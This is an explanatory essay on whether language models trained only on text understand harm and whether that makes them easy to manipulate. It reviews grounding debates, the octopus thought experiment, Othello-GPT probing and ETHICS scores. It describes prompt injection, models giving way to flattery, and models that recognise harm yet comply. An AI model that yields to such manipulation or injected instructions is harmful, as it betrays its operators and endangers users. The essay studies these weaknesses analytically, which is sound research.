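# Do Language Models Trained Only to Predict Text Understand Harm, and Does That Make Them Easy to Manipulate?

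## What the argument claims and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers build a model by training a neural network on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting it until it predicts well how each passage continues. Some philosophers, computer scientists and security researchers doubt that this training gives a model any understanding of what the text describes. Whether models understand harm matters in practice because people ask them about medicines and threats, and give them control of email accounts and other software. A model that doesn't understand what an injury is may have no defence against someone who tries to persuade it to cause one.

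Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The model's training consists only of predicting text.
2. So its words are not grounded: nothing connects them to the things they are about.
3. So it has no grounded understanding of harm.
4. So it cannot tell a good reason from a manipulative one.
5. So people can influence it easily, whether openly or subtly.

Few writers defend all five steps in this form. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan come closest in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Prompt injection means inserting instructions into the text a model processes so that it does something its operator forbade. Schneier and Raghavan describe language models as "untethered from the real world", say that they reduce every layer of social context to similarity between texts, and conclude that the models are far more gullible than people.

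*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the fullest recent defence of the first three steps. It describes text generation as a random walk from word to word, with probabilities the model learned from its training text, and lists seven points at which human and machine judgement differ. The four that matter most for harm are grounding, motivation, causal reasoning and value. According to the paper, a model estimates which words are likely, but it has no stake in what happens, builds no picture of causes and never weighs anything morally.

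Millière (2025) defends the last two steps without relying on the middle of the argument. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, he argues that language models are open to manipulation because training gives them shallow habits of response but no ability to reason about which norm should take priority when two conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. His argument does not depend on grounding, and he also co-wrote a well-known paper arguing that some language models' words *are* grounded. A reader can therefore accept step 5 and reject step 2.

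Earlier versions of the argument were about models that are now several generations old. Researchers at the AI company Imbue started from the fact that GPT-3 (2020) predicts the next token, and showed that simple rewordings of ethical scenarios made it fail systematically. In an essay published in Communications of the ACM soon after ChatGPT's release, Gary Marcus described the chatbot's ethical guardrails as driven "more by text similarity than any true moral calculus".

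### What predicting text rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm, and adds up the results across the text:

loss = Σ −log p(token | preceding text)

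With natural logarithms, the actual next word adds 0.22 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, 1.61 if the model gave it 0.2, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the total loss for a passage is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole passage. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or whether anyone gets hurt. Training shifts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of training text.

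Representing what causes injuries can help a model predict text about them. Suppose a story reads, "She took the pan out of the oven by its bare handle, and soon her palm was covered in", and the next word is "blisters". A model that used only the last few words might divide most of its probability among flour, paint, blood and blisters, giving "blisters" 0.2. A model whose internal activity in some way represented that the handle was hot and that hot metal burns skin might give it 0.8, which would lower the loss on that word by 1.39. Perhaps a simple association between "oven", "palm" and "blisters" would work as well. But if the story had mentioned that the oven had been broken all week, "grease" would be a better guess, and relying on that association would increase the model's loss.

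Medical textbooks, accident reports, court judgments and novels contain many such passages. Training therefore steadily but indirectly favours internal states that predict what heat, blades, poisons and falls do to bodies. The loss function does not measure how fully these states develop. A language model might predict most of these passages correctly from a large enough stock of associations, and even an accurate internal model of causes would not by itself be understanding.

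Quattrociocchi and colleagues think models track co-occurrence and don't learn causal structure. They cite experiments in which performance dropped substantially when researchers asked models about unseen or hypothetical causal relations. But a partial causal model would produce such a drop too, so the evidence is weaker than they need. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that people who write texts live in the world, so the patterns of their language carry its "imprint". In a 2026 summary of the paper's final version, they add the case of models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers who examined the insides of such models found that they can encode the position on the board, in a form that affects which move the model predicts. This shows that prediction can produce a model of what lies behind the text. It leaves open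 whether prediction does so for harm, because human injury lacks the exact rules of a board game.

Both sides should accept that the loss measures how well the model fits the text, whether or not the text is true. If a quack recommends a poisonous cure, the model lowers its loss by predicting the recommendation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue more generally that true and false continuations come from the same distribution, and that nothing in the sampling separates them. That seems right as a description of the output, but it does not follow that the model represents the two alike internally. The same body of text also contains the coroner's report on the quack's patient, and predicting both documents well may require some account of both what the quack believed and what the poison did.

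### Base models and the assistants built on them

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage of next-token prediction. Researchers call a model that has only been pretrained a base model. Base models make poor assistants. Millière describes how the original GPT-3 often responded to a factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Such models also showed no particular tendency to refuse. Given the title of a manual for making a biological weapon, one would probably continue with the manual.

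Companies turn base models into assistants by post-training, which typically has two parts. The first is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on example requests with suitable responses. The second is preference tuning, which aims to improve the quality of the responses. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, sample several responses to each, and have people compare them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They then train a second model to predict these preferences and use its predictions as the reward for adjusting the first model.

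So step 1, taken literally, is about base models, but nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one. An assistant's training did include a signal about harm, because raters marked down harmful answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that such feedback only adjusts statistical tendencies and creates no commitment to any value. They may be right, but the argument's last step is about how models behave, and a reliable tendency to refuse would protect people with or without such a commitment.

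Post-training also complicates the evidence for step 5. Schneier and Raghavan observe that developers design assistants to please, which makes them more likely to grant a request, and they call overconfidence and obsequiousness "training choices". They say nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. When an assistant gives way to flattery, the cause may be the later training that made it agreeable, and the example would then be weak evidence about learning from text. Tests on recent base models don't fully separate the two causes, because the web pages in their training data now include a good deal of assistants' output.

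### Five senses of "grounded"

Step 2 depends on a word that researchers use in several ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it stands for, as "burn" in a hospital record connects to an injury on a particular person's arm.
- Sensorimotor grounding ties a concept to sensory or motor representations within the same system, as a cook's concept of a burn involves the remembered sting and the jerk of the hand.
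- Relational grounding ties a word to other words, as "poison" hangs together with "toxic", "dose" and "antidote".
- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, as when a nurse on a helpline asks a caller who "took too many" how many, and of what.
- Epistemic grounding ties an expression to a stored body of information, as when a program looks up a drug's name in a database of dangerous interactions.

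Pretraining on text plainly gives a model relational grounding but no sensorimotor grounding, since a text-only model has never felt or seen a burn. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the conclusion critics often draw from this lack, that the model's words are about nothing. Linking the word "burn" to an image of a burn links one representation to another, and does not explain how the image comes to be about burns. The same is true of links to other words, to a conversation partner's words or to a database. Only referential grounding connects words to the world, so step 2 depends on that sense of grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them on this point but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

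Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from philosophical theories of representation. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. Second, evolution, learning or training must have produced or preserved the state because it carries that information. The second condition is meant to allow for error, since a state can misrepresent only if there is something it is supposed to track.

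They think text can satisfy the first condition, as it often does for people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned of it from other people's words, yet their thoughts about its dangers are still about uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, because a base model's immediate job is to predict tokens, and success at that job is a matter of language alone. Their main argument therefore rests on post-training. When developers reward accurate answers, internal states survive training partly because they match how things are. For prediction alone they make only a tentative case, strongest in narrow domains such as the board game. This limits how far they can be cited against step 2, since their confidence is mostly about assistants and the literal claim concerns base models.

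Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that learns English by tapping a telegraph cable supports the opposite intuition, that all the meaning lies with the human readers. Even if that intuition is wrong, step 3 could still be right, because it is about understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have internal states with content without understanding anything.

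### Four abilities inside "understanding harm"

"Understanding harm" is too broad to test as a single ability because it covers at least four, and a system could have some without the others. The case of a small child alone in a parked car illustrates the differences.

Recognising harm means distinguishing internally between a harmful situation, such as a child left alone in a hot car, and a harmless one, such as the same child in the same car with a parent at the wheel. Tracking severity means registering that an hour in July sun is far worse than two minutes on a cool morning. Aversion to harm is a disposition to avoid or refuse what the system recognises as harmful, for instance by declining to help someone keep passers-by from noticing the child. The term doesn't imply that the system feels anything. The remaining ability is knowing whether the case is real, since the description may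 come from a novelist, an examiner running a test, or someone actually in the car park.

In an example about recognition, Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a model reading the line "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript may mistake a threat for a neutral statement because it has no access to tone or gesture. But a person reading the transcript has no access to them either, and a fair test of recognition would give both the same text. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to their paper, makes a similar objection to the whole comparison. It argues that the comparison includes the human's full biological, social and institutional setting but reduces the machine to its generative core, so much of the gap between them comes from the premises.

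Recognition is also the least demanding of the four. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, calls detecting moral content "a low bar" and reports that, on moral dilemmas, the models it examined represent the tension between considerations rather than a verdict already reached. A model might recognize that a request is harmful and comply anyway. The older base models that Millière describes, which had no disposition to refuse, may have done that. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justified actions at a low stage of moral reasoning with arguments at a high stage, so speaking eloquently about harm is poor evidence that a model is averse to it.

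Schneier and Raghavan illustrate the question of what is real with a fast-food example. A chatbot asked whether a worker should hand a customer all the money in the cash drawer will answer no. But they say the chatbot cannot tell whether it is actually running the drive-through or only responding to a hypothetical scenario. Such an error can do great damage even when the other three abilities are sound, as when an actor who understands what bullets do fires a real gun he believes is a prop.

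### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and groups the main theories by whether they treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) give a working definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study of models manipulating people. They say that rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if these withstand the target's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

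If step 4 is correct and a language model cannot weigh reasons, then under this definition nobody can manipulate it, because it has no reasoning to bypass. The argument therefore needs a definition that assumes less about the target's psychology. Manipulability can instead mean how far a model's judgement or conduct moves in response to cues that give no good reason for the change. Experimenters can measure this by varying the cue while holding fixed every fact that bears on the decision. Suppose someone asks whether the child will be all right in the car. If the answer softens because the person adds that the air conditioning is on and a grandparent is in the next seat, the model has responded properly to information. If it softens because the person praises the model's wisdom or claims that all the other parents do it, the model has been manipulated.

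Manipulation can be overt or subtle. Flattery, nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and false urgency are overt because anyone can notice the push in the words. Subtle manipulation changes how a choice looks without visibly pushing. The encyclopedia's example is an operation that patients are more likely to choose when they hear it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear it has a 10% fatality rate. The figures are equivalent, so patients have no good reason to choose differently.

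The boundary is not always clear. People routinely accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this is hardly manipulation. A model that answers more freely when a user claims to be a nurse may be giving some weight to weak evidence. How much weight is too much depends on what the user wants and on whether anyone can check the claim. The encyclopedia also allows that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation.

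Resisting persuasion is not always good. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared ways of training models to handle pressure from a conversation partner. Training them only to resist generally helped them keep correct answers, but left them unable to accept a correction when they were wrong. A model trained this way would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of bad arguments, so evidence on step 5 is worth much more when the experimenter also tried good ones.

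With the terms fixed, the move from step 3 to step 5 looks less secure. Schneier and Raghavan themselves describe a caller who, in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers of fast-food restaurants to strip-search their employees. Those managers had bodies and lifelong experience of fear and humiliation, but they were still manipulated. A crude filter that blocks any message containing a listed word has no notion of harm, yet it is immune to flattery, although a misspelling might get past it. Grounding is therefore not enough for resistance, and not always required. Millière argues that people still tend to resist manipulation better than models because they can stop and deliberate about which of two conflicting norms matters more in the situation. Models trained to reason at length still lacked this ability when Millière wrote. If that is correct, connecting a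 model to cameras and a robot body would not reduce the weakness.

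## The octopus thought experiment and the bear attack

The best-known argument for steps 2 and 3 is a thought experiment about an octopus. The computational linguists Bender and Koller used it in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) to argue that a system trained only on text, however much, cannot learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) At the time, GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, counted as a large model, and Bender and Koller were responding to colleagues who had begun to describe such models as understanding language.

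### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Each finds a telegraph that earlier visitors left, and they start exchanging messages over an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that cannot visit or observe the islands, taps the cable and listens. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time, O can predict very accurately how B will answer A, and it notices which words appear in similar contexts. Since O has never encountered the things the words refer to, it could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

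One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and begins answering A as if it were B. O manages small talk well, because A and B mostly sent each other trivial notes to get through the long evenings, and a reply to such a note only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. The reply may well satisfy A, but Bender and Koller say that if it does, she alone has given it its meaning.

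Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and frantically asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means. This would expose O, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

A dies because O, the only one reading her messages, cannot tell from this one that her life is in danger. O means her no harm, and nobody has manipulated it. In the terms of the previous section, O fails to recognise harm and doesn't know that the case is real.

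### Form, meaning and the conclusion

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language. They take that something to be a communicative intent, which is whatever the speaker is trying to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains each pair (e, i) where a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. When A telegraphs about the bear, her intent concerns an actual animal and her own body. Bender and Koller add a second relation, which pairs each expression with its standing meaning, the part of its meaning that stays the same across uses. Standing meanings also involve something outside language, because they must be testable for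 truth against a model of the world.

They conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" means that no experiment is needed to establish this. More text would not help, since the thought experiment already lets the octopus listen for as long as it likes. Their reason is that form alone does not contain enough signal for a learner to recover either relation. The argument depends on that premise, and most replies attack it or the definition of meaning.

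The octopus thought experiment builds on two older arguments. In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The room appears to understand Chinese to people outside, but Searle argues that nothing in it does, even if its answers are perfect. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, when each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict that their system will eventually make mistakes and fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", so a system's performance could be evidence against their argument but not against his.

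Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only on string prediction, which today describes a base model. They say their argument does not apply once training includes information beyond form. Their example is a reading-comprehension dataset that labels how one piece of text relates to another, from which a sufficiently sophisticated network "might learn some aspects of meaning". Human ratings of which answers are accurate or harmful seem to be information of that kind too. If so, the octopus argument doesn't apply to the assistants people use, even by Bender and Koller's own reasoning.

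They also cite evidence about how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not when they heard recordings. These findings show that human infants with a few years of exposure need interaction, but they are weak evidence about what any possible learner could extract from any amount of text.

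### GPT-2 and the bear

In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2 through a public website, and the model continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" Because GPT-2 continues texts, they then gave it a better chance by writing a scene in which a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks, and a survivalist starts to answer. They printed the first five continuations it produced. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait until the bear is gone and then give her all the sticks. In another, she tells him to place the sticks over his head, and says his heart will then stop and he will not feel fear. In a third, she tells him to strap the sticks to his chest and run. When Bender and Koller replaced the survivalist with the film character Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the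 bear and die.

In the same appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM". The broader claim soon proved wrong. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt.

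Later models can also answer the bear question. A current assistant will tell A to back away rather than run, to make herself look large, and how to use the sticks if the bear attacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite models' plausible answers to questions about things like coconut catapults as a challenge to the original prediction. Answers from assistants are limited evidence, because post-training puts assistants outside the argument, and because the web text they learned from contains a lot of bear-safety advice and years of discussion of this very octopus. GPT-3's sums are better evidence because a base model produced them.

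Bender and Koller discuss one possible success of this kind themselves. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller write that if those systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that the result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who responds this way each time a model passes a test can always keep the conclusion. It then no longer predicts anything about what models do, which is the whole subject of step 5.

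### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Researchers in the field disagree about the octopus thought experiment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language processing researchers accepted that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes what it should prove, that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Even a concrete term like "postage stamp" is loosely tied to objects. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online, and nobody who knows the word has considered every case. Roughly, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter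 so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts.

The theory is appealing when applied to harm because much of what a person knows about the word "lethal" is how it relates to doses, bodies, antidotes, intentions and blame, and people write about all of these. Piantadosi and Hill cite Grand and colleagues (2022), who found that word representations learned from text captured graded scales, including one from "safe" to "dangerous".

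Piantadosi and Hill think a learner can recover conceptual roles from text, at least partly, because human concepts generated the text and a learner can infer causes from their effects, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion. They also draw an analogy to a surprising result about dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to fixed rules), which is that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one. This is only an analogy, because the theorems hold under mathematical conditions that nobody has shown human thought and writing to meet. But it does make it harder to be confident, before looking at the evidence, that text contains too little information.

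Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. Whether this matters depends on the task. O would have to recognise a coconut to fetch one, but it can help A against the bear by sending her words, because A can see the bear and the sticks herself. O needs to know that a long stick keeps an animal farther away than a short one, that a person can sharpen wood or bind it with rope, and that running may provoke a chase. These are relations between concepts, which O might have learned if A and B had talked enough about animals and tools. They mostly exchanged trivial notes, so O may fail as much because it read too little about these subjects as because it lacks contact with the world.

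Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a harder problem for the theory. Indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, but only some of them fit our world. If a model's network fits, that can't be luck, so something must connect at least part of it to the world more directly. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that people living in this world wrote the training text. That is reasonable, but it relies on a causal link to the world, so relations between concepts alone don't explain the fit.

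### How much of the world a text gives away

Bender and Koller think a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub would have no way to run one, because the text of a program does not include what the program does. Colleagues pointed out to them that much of that code contains unit tests, which state that a given input should produce a given output. Bender and Koller conceded that the meaning of Java "could conceivably be learned" from these tests, but only by a learner whose developer had equipped it to recognise them, which would be partial grounding.

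In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized this exchange mathematically. Their learner never sees what an expression stands for, but it can query an oracle to find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. A test such as "assert x == 4" gives the same kind of information about a program. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions so that comparing two representations gives the same result as comparing the values.

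The learner can succeed when the language is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value in every context, as in arithmetic without variables. The learner can go through all expressions in a fixed order and represent e by the first one that the oracle marks as equal to e. "2+2" and "3+1" then get the same representation, even though the learner has no concept of a number.

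The result reverses when the value of an expression can change with context. Merrill and colleagues construct a class of languages for which no single procedure can succeed, essentially because two expressions may agree in every context up to some hidden threshold and differ beyond it. A learner that has asked finitely many questions cannot know whether the threshold lies just past its last question or does not exist. Natural language has many expressions whose value changes with context, such as "I," which depends on who is speaking, and "a safe dose," which depends on who takes it.

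The proof's assumptions make learning easier in one way and harder in another. The oracle answers truthfully about any context, whereas people lie and leave the obvious unsaid. In this respect real text is a poorer source than the proof assumes, which makes the negative result more worrying. On the other hand, Merrill and colleagues require a single procedure that, after a finite number of questions, is exactly right about every expression in every language of the class. A learner that failed only on strange expressions in contrived languages would count as a failure. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of complete success, but it doesn't establish how closely a model can approximate meaning in English, or whether its errors would involve dangerous things such as poisons and knives.

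As the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick has argued in this debate, we need experiments to find out what networks actually learn. The clearest evidence comes from the board-game models mentioned earlier, which were trained on Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network of the same type as GPT on transcripts of games. The transcripts listed only the squares played, in order. They didn't describe the board, which squares were neighbours or how discs changed colour. The network was trained to predict the next move, and its predictions were almost always legal.

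The opening shows why that is hard to do from the transcript alone. At the start, white has discs on d4 and e5 and black has discs on e4 and d5. Black plays d3, which traps the white disc on d4 and turns it black. The transcript now contains only "d3", and white's legal replies are c3, e3 and c5. White can play c3 only because the disc on d4 changed colour, which isn't recorded in the transcript. Later in a game, one disc may change colour many times.

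To test whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were highly accurate, but only when they were themselves small neural networks, so they may have been doing some of the computing. These probes classified each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could then read the answer from a simple direction in the network's activity, without using a neural network as the probe, which removed much of that doubt.

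A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also altered the internal activity to change the colour of one disc in the network's representation of the board, then checked which moves it predicted. In the opening above, turning d4 back to white should remove c3 from the legal replies and add d2, f4 and d6. Across many positions, the predictions shifted to fit the edited board, even when the actual list of moves implied a different board.

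Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strong claim that a network trained to predict sequences can represent only which items tend to follow which. It built and used a model of the hidden board state that produced the sequence. The result doesn't directly refute Bender and Koller, because an Othello move has no communicative intent in their sense and the network could not point to a wooden board. Harm also doesn't follow exact rules as a game does. The messages on a telegraph cable don't determine what a bear will do, and many texts about bears are jokes or fairy tales.

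### Words that borrow their reference

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that referring to something requires much less than sceptics suppose. A sceptic may say that a network could mirror the structure of the world without talking about it. The paper imagines ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it, while the ants have said nothing. Luke read that sentence in a short article, and it is all he has ever learned about Peano. He refers to Peano even though he has no experience of him, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is false.

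According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano himself. They draw on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that reference depends on such outside links, a view called externalism. Putnam observed that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has said something false. The word still refers to beeches, because the speaker defers to the community and its experts. A language model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words refer too, whether or not it has any access to their history.

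Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument about whether a language model counts as a member of the speech community. They consider the objection that a member must be able to draw the right inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", and answer that language models are good at exactly these connections between words. They also reject the requirement that a speaker's intention to refer depend on substantial true beliefs, because Luke would not meet it. They set aside the question of whether the model itself, rather than its words, refers.

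Both arguments may be right. Bender and Koller argue that a system cannot *learn* the relation between words and the world from form, while Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words *have* that relation whether or not the system has learned it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are correct, their argument undermines step 2, since something does connect the model's words to things, but it barely affects step 3. A walker who cannot tell a death cap from an edible mushroom still refers to death caps when she uses the name, but she may still cook one by mistake.

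### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière set a condition that Luke doesn't meet, which is that training must have preserved an internal state because that state carries information about the world. They extend their argument from post-training to cover harmlessness, since avoiding harmful output, in their view, depends on how outputs lead to consequences in the world. But they rest their case mainly on factual accuracy, where the link is clearest.

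Harmlessness is a weaker example, because raters who mark down a dangerous answer usually see the answer but not what happens to anyone who follows it. Training may then preserve an internal state that tracks what raters disapprove of rather than what causes harm. The two overlap for an obvious request, such as a recipe for nerve gas, but differ when raters miss a harm or when harmless text sounds alarming. A model that had learned to track disapproval would satisfy Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions with respect to raters, who are also part of the world, but it would still handle harm badly.

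Their tentative argument for base models is based on efficiency. People can describe the same state of affairs in a vast number of ways, so a network needs less capacity to represent the state of affairs than to memorise the descriptions. Minimising the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as far as possible, and the best compression of text about a structured subject follows the structure of what produced the text. This is a good reason to expect training to push networks towards representing states of affairs, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite network will end up doing so.

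The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has objected that it would be odd if a comparatively small round of fine-tuning determined whether a model's states are about anything, since most of what makes the models impressive comes from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that pretraining accounts for most of the performance but deny that this bears on whether the states have content. Simple organisms have states with content, they reply, and a complex machine might produce impressive output without any. A reader of their online summary asked why the internal states of a heating system's controller would not count as representations too, since engineers also tune the controller until those states guide the system well. The comparison shows that their notion of grounding requires very little.

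Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that all these accounts oversimplify reference by treating it as a link between one word and one thing. The paper instead proposes a "referential profile", the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and corrections through which speakers converge on a thing or situation. A profile for "overdose" would include the symptoms, the telephone call, the fear in the caller's voice and the doctor who corrects the caller about the amount. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model can have at most a derivative profile, assembled in training from the traces that people's dealings with the world left in language. Rhee treats directions inside models that correspond to emotions as indirect evidence for such profiles, but denies that they show human reference or understanding.

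This account is the most useful for studying harm because it ties reference to things we can observe. Rhee notes that nobody can inspect another speaker's inner link to Paris. We judge that people are talking about Paris from how they distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to the topic. By that standard, if a model called a dose deadly in one message and harmless in the next because the user had complimented it, that would be evidence that its profile of the drug was poor. Resistance to manipulation would then be part of the test for reference, and nobody could predict from the form of the training data whether a model would pass.

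### From meaning to manipulation

If all the replies fail and Bender and Koller are right about base models, O cannot work out what A wants from her words. That would not mean A could talk O into anything, because O's answers depend on how B used to answer. O praises the catapult because B gave praise readily. If B had been a stubborn pacifist who refused every request to do with weapons, O would have learned to refuse too. Flattery would influence O about as much as it used to influence B, but O would still be unable to help A survive the bear attack.

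Step 5 therefore needs a further premise, roughly that only a grasp of meaning can keep a system's response to harm steady when the wording changes. One argument for this premise starts from Bender and Koller's point that people constantly produce new communicative intents, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. If O went by similarity of wording, A could get past the pacifist's refusals by phrasing a violent request in a way that B had never refused. This argument assumes that O has only similarity of wording to go by. Othello-GPT learned only from sequences of moves, yet its predictions followed the position on the board. Finding out whether larger models track harm in the same way requires studying their internal workings and behaviour, because a definition of meaning cannot settle the question.

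Coelho Mollo and Millière's account gives another reason to doubt that grounding determines how easily a model can be manipulated. They hold that grounding depends on a model's history, and they consider two models with exactly the same parameters. One went through pretraining and post-training, while the other reached the same parameters through pretraining alone, by an extraordinary coincidence. They conclude that some states are grounded in the first model but not in the second. Yet the two would respond identically to every message, so a trick would work equally often on both. On this account, a model's resistance to manipulation depends on how its parameters process messages, and referential grounding as such cannot increase it.

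Base models may be easy to steer because they predict what a particular speaker would say, even if they know the advice is harmful. Bender and Koller noticed that the characters in their prompt made a big difference to GPT-2's advice. To predict text well, a model has to give Crocodile Dundee different lines from a survivalist, however well it understands bears, just as it has to predict a quack's poisonous cure. The speaker's name is strong evidence about the next word, even though it doesn't affect how someone should respond to a bear.

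## Moral categories inside models that have only read text

Othello-GPT learned to represent the game board from lists of moves alone. Researchers testing whether ordinary text produces anything comparable for harm have mostly looked for moral categories, because psychologists have already sorted many examples of wrongdoing into types. The first results, around 2020, were discouraging.

### GPT-3's scores and a direction in BERT

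*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 test items about clear-cut cases. In the justice items, a model judges whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable. In the duty items, it judges whether an excuse or a supposed responsibility is reasonable, and in the virtue items, whether a character trait fits a short scene. In two further sets, it judges which of two situations is more pleasant and whether a narrator has clearly done wrong. GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training on the task. The table gives its scores in per cent. The researchers filtered the items in the hard test to reduce superficial cues.

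| Task | Guessing | GPT-3, ordinary test | GPT-3, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Duties | 6.3 | 15.9 | 9.5 |
| Virtue | 8.2 | 18.2 | 9.5 |
| Pleasantness | 50.0 | 73.7 | 64.8 |
| Commonsense morality | 50.0 | 73.3 | 66.0 |

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey by Weidinger and colleagues, cited GPT-3's results on virtue as evidence that language models do not meaningfully represent core ethical concepts.

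The scoring makes GPT-3 look worse than it was. On justice, duties and virtue, a model earned credit only if it got a whole group of related items right. Random guessing gets a group of four justice items right one time in sixteen, which is the 6.3% in the table. GPT-3 scored 15.2%, which is what a model would score if it got about 62% of single items right and its mistakes were independent. An accuracy of 62% is still poor, but on the two tasks closest to harm, GPT-3 got nearly three-quarters of the items right on the ordinary test.

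RoBERTa-large, a smaller model, made stranger mistakes after Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it to rate how pleasant situations are. It rated "Everyone on Earth died" as more pleasant than "I got into a severe car accident", and it scored a half-full cup much higher than a half-empty one.

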